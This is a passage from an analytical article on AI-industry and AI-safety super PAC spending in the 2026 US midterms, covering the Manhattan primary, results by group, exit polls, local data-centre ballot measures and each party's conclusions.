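None of these sums was large for this election. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million. AI companies and executives also gave directly to politicians. Citation Needed, White's site, lists more than $100,000 in these donations to each of the campaigns of Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader.

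### The Manhattan primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who once worked as a data scientist at Palantir, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. When he ran for a Manhattan seat in the House, Leading the Future made him its first major target. It started advertising against him in December 2025, six months before the Democratic primary.

In its advertisements, it told Democrats that they couldn't trust Bores, but did not argue that the RAISE Act was a bad law. It pointed out that Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 on Bores's first campaign in 2022, and in one advertisement it asked whether that was who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". Public First presented the RAISE Act in its advertisements as the reason to elect Bores.

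Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and other pro-safety groups brought the total to $19 million. One of those groups, Dream NYC, got most of its money from an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety.

Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," and then promised much the same AI regulation as Bores had. Leading the Future therefore defeated Bores without changing what the district's representative was likely to do about AI.

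It is also hard to say how much Leading the Future's money contributed to Bores's defeat. People expected Lasher to win, and he had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The pro-safety groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as the $8 million Leading the Future spent, but Bloomberg's and Leading the Future's money together came to $18 million, almost as much as those groups spent.

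Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that it will attack anyone who regulates AI without consulting the industry, and Public First promises to defend them. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might well work on an issue other than AI, especially without $19 million in support.

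But the race also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected to it so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said he would not give again.

### Results by network and party

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates supported by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of the 17 candidates supported by Public First won. A larger share of the industry network's candidates won, but it lost the races in which its help might have mattered most.

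| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (supported) | Won with Jared Moskowitz in Florida and others, mostly in safe seats | Won safe seats; lost with Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina |
| Public First (supported) | Won with Wiener in California, Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Brian Poindexter in Ohio | Won with Pete Ricketts in Nebraska; lost with four House candidates in Texas, Alabama and Florida |
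| Alliance for a Better Future (supported) | None named | Lost with Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa |
| Tomorrow Together (opposed) | None | All six targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance (opposed) | Jimmy Gomez of California lost | Four targets lost |

Wiener wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, and Rutinel helped design Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Both will now be able to work on federal law.

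The Alliance for a Better Future spent about $2 million on three races it lost. Given the group's stated aims, these losses belong with those of the Republicans Public First backed, but Gage counts them as losses for the industry's side. Conservative supporters of AI safeguards therefore did even worse than her summary suggests.

Graham's defeat was the most surprising. Donald Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024 and chosen her for the race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned for stronger protection of children online. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham, but federal records available three days after the election showed only $3.2 million.

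### Why the results don't show what the money did

Most of Leading the Future's winners were in safe seats. Suppose 45 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help. It could then expect

0.95 × 45 ≈ 43 winners

even if its advertisements had no effect at all. The network may still have had good reasons to support them, because a member of Congress who is grateful for help might take its calls. That would help it to block or dilute a bill, which is easier than passing one.

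The Democratic wave, a gain of more than 40 House seats, makes the competitive races hard to interpret. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Public First's results fit this explanation well. The network supported candidates of both parties for the same reason, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. The results alone can't show whether those Republicans would have done worse without its help.

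The populist groups' perfect record partly reflects whom they chose to attack. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people who lost were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million campaign against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas became public only 11 days before the election (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). By then, campaigners could see which incumbents were struggling.

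Gomez is the exception, because he is a Democrat and a national swing to his party can't explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, and supported Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. His defeat is therefore the best evidence of the group's influence, though it is one race and he may have had other weaknesses.

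Money probably mattered more in primaries, where voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. An Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS found that only 5% of the two largest networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In one Montana Republican primary, a super PAC in Leading the Future's network spent $877,000, and its candidate beat Al Olszewski by 30 points. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, narrowly survived a challenge from the left with more than $1.6 million from Public First. Such a sum is most likely to have been decisive in a close race like hers.

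Even if an advertisement decided a race, that would not show that voters shared the donors' views on AI, because both networks mostly avoided the subject. Their advertisements praised one candidate for standing up to drug companies and another for having Trump's approval. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* quotes a Leading the Future strategist who said its candidates understood the need for a national framework on AI. Voters may not have known that the group was spending money on these candidates for that reason.

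The donors also do not always get the policy they want. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future helped in Florida's race for governor, later supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI.

### The exit poll

In NBC News' exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres either "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress. These voters backed Democrats by 65% to 33%. Two-thirds of all voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

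The arithmetic gives a fuller picture of the 56%:

- 56% × 65% ≈ 36% of all voters named the issue and voted Democratic.
- 56% × 33% ≈ 18% named it and voted Republican.

Nearly one voter in five thought AI and data centres were important and still voted Republican. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reports that, in the network's own exit poll, most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area but predominantly voted for their party.

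The poll can't show how many people changed their vote because of AI. Democrats had campaigned on data centres for about a year, so someone who had already decided to vote for them might agree that the issue was important. Voters can also call several issues "major". Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. When Blue Rose Research had voters rank 39 issues in June, AI came 29th, though it had risen faster than any other issue.

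A survey of 1,000 adults from August provides somewhat better evidence. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 48% of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House, and 25% for a Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that the issue itself may have moved some votes, but people also adopt the opinions of candidates they already like.

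The NBC question also does not measure concern about catastrophic risk separately, because it combined AI with data centres. A voter worried about extinction would have given the same answer as one worried about an electricity bill.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers use different definitions, and a consultancy cited in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counted 44 restrictive measures that passed. About half of the measures were in Ohio.

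Many of the new rules are limited in scope. The most common type caps a facility's electricity demand, usually at 25 megawatts. Others restrict building on farmland, require a public vote before construction, or pause construction for a fixed period, such as 180 days.

Voters had plenty of reasons to support these measures besides fear of superintelligence, though people with that fear might welcome anything that slows the construction of data centres. When people were asked in the August survey to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry, and that group would include people worried about jobs or chatbots as well as extinction.

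CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good also tend to oppose local data centres. A resident who dislikes AI in general may be more willing to believe that a data centre will be a bad neighbour. But measures against data centres restrict where companies build, and analysts expect some projects to move elsewhere, which would not stop recursive self-improvement.

One investment analyst told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. That is unlikely, because many issues ranked above AI in the exit poll. Data centres may still have mattered in some states. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and won by about five points in a state that Trump had carried three times. Before the vote, the Republican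 Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor" around Husted's neck.

### What each party concluded

Democrats quickly announced plans to use their majority. Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the ban on superintelligence, said the House must make protecting "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that technology executives would need to plant new forests to replace the paper for his subpoenas. Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and to demand transparency and technical standards for AI. By mid-November another Democratic group was working on an AI agenda for the 2028 presidential election, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

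Catastrophic risk played a small part in the midterms. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible presidential candidate, said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning of human extinction. But most of the winning campaigns were about electricity bills, children and the power of rich companies. Democrats could become the party that opposes the AI industry without agreeing on what to do about the risk of losing control of AI.

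Some Republicans wanted their party to change course. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said that "beat China" had not resonated with voters where the party needed it to. An anonymous Republican strategist who works with technology groups made a narrower criticism, that the party had explained its policies badly, which it could fix without changing the policies.

Republicans who had already turned against data centres gained little from it. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had once promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said the pause was "in name only". Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, also switched and lost his race for the Senate. Other Republicans might conclude that they should switch earlier, or that switching is pointless. Trump showed no sign of switching.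 Days after the election, he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

The election widened the gap between the parties in Congress. Democrats gained two members who had written state AI laws, while most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost. But the Democrats have 56 senators, four short of the 60 votes a bill usually needs to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

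Campaigners for AI regulation disagree about whether to make it a partisan issue. Public First wants support from both parties, which its losses in Republican races make harder to get. Guardrails Alliance wants Democrats to be the party that opposes the AI industry's political spending. If it succeeds, the industry will have fewer Democrats to support and more reason to give to Republicans. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028. Campaign funding could therefore push the parties further apart, even if their voters are equally worried about AI.
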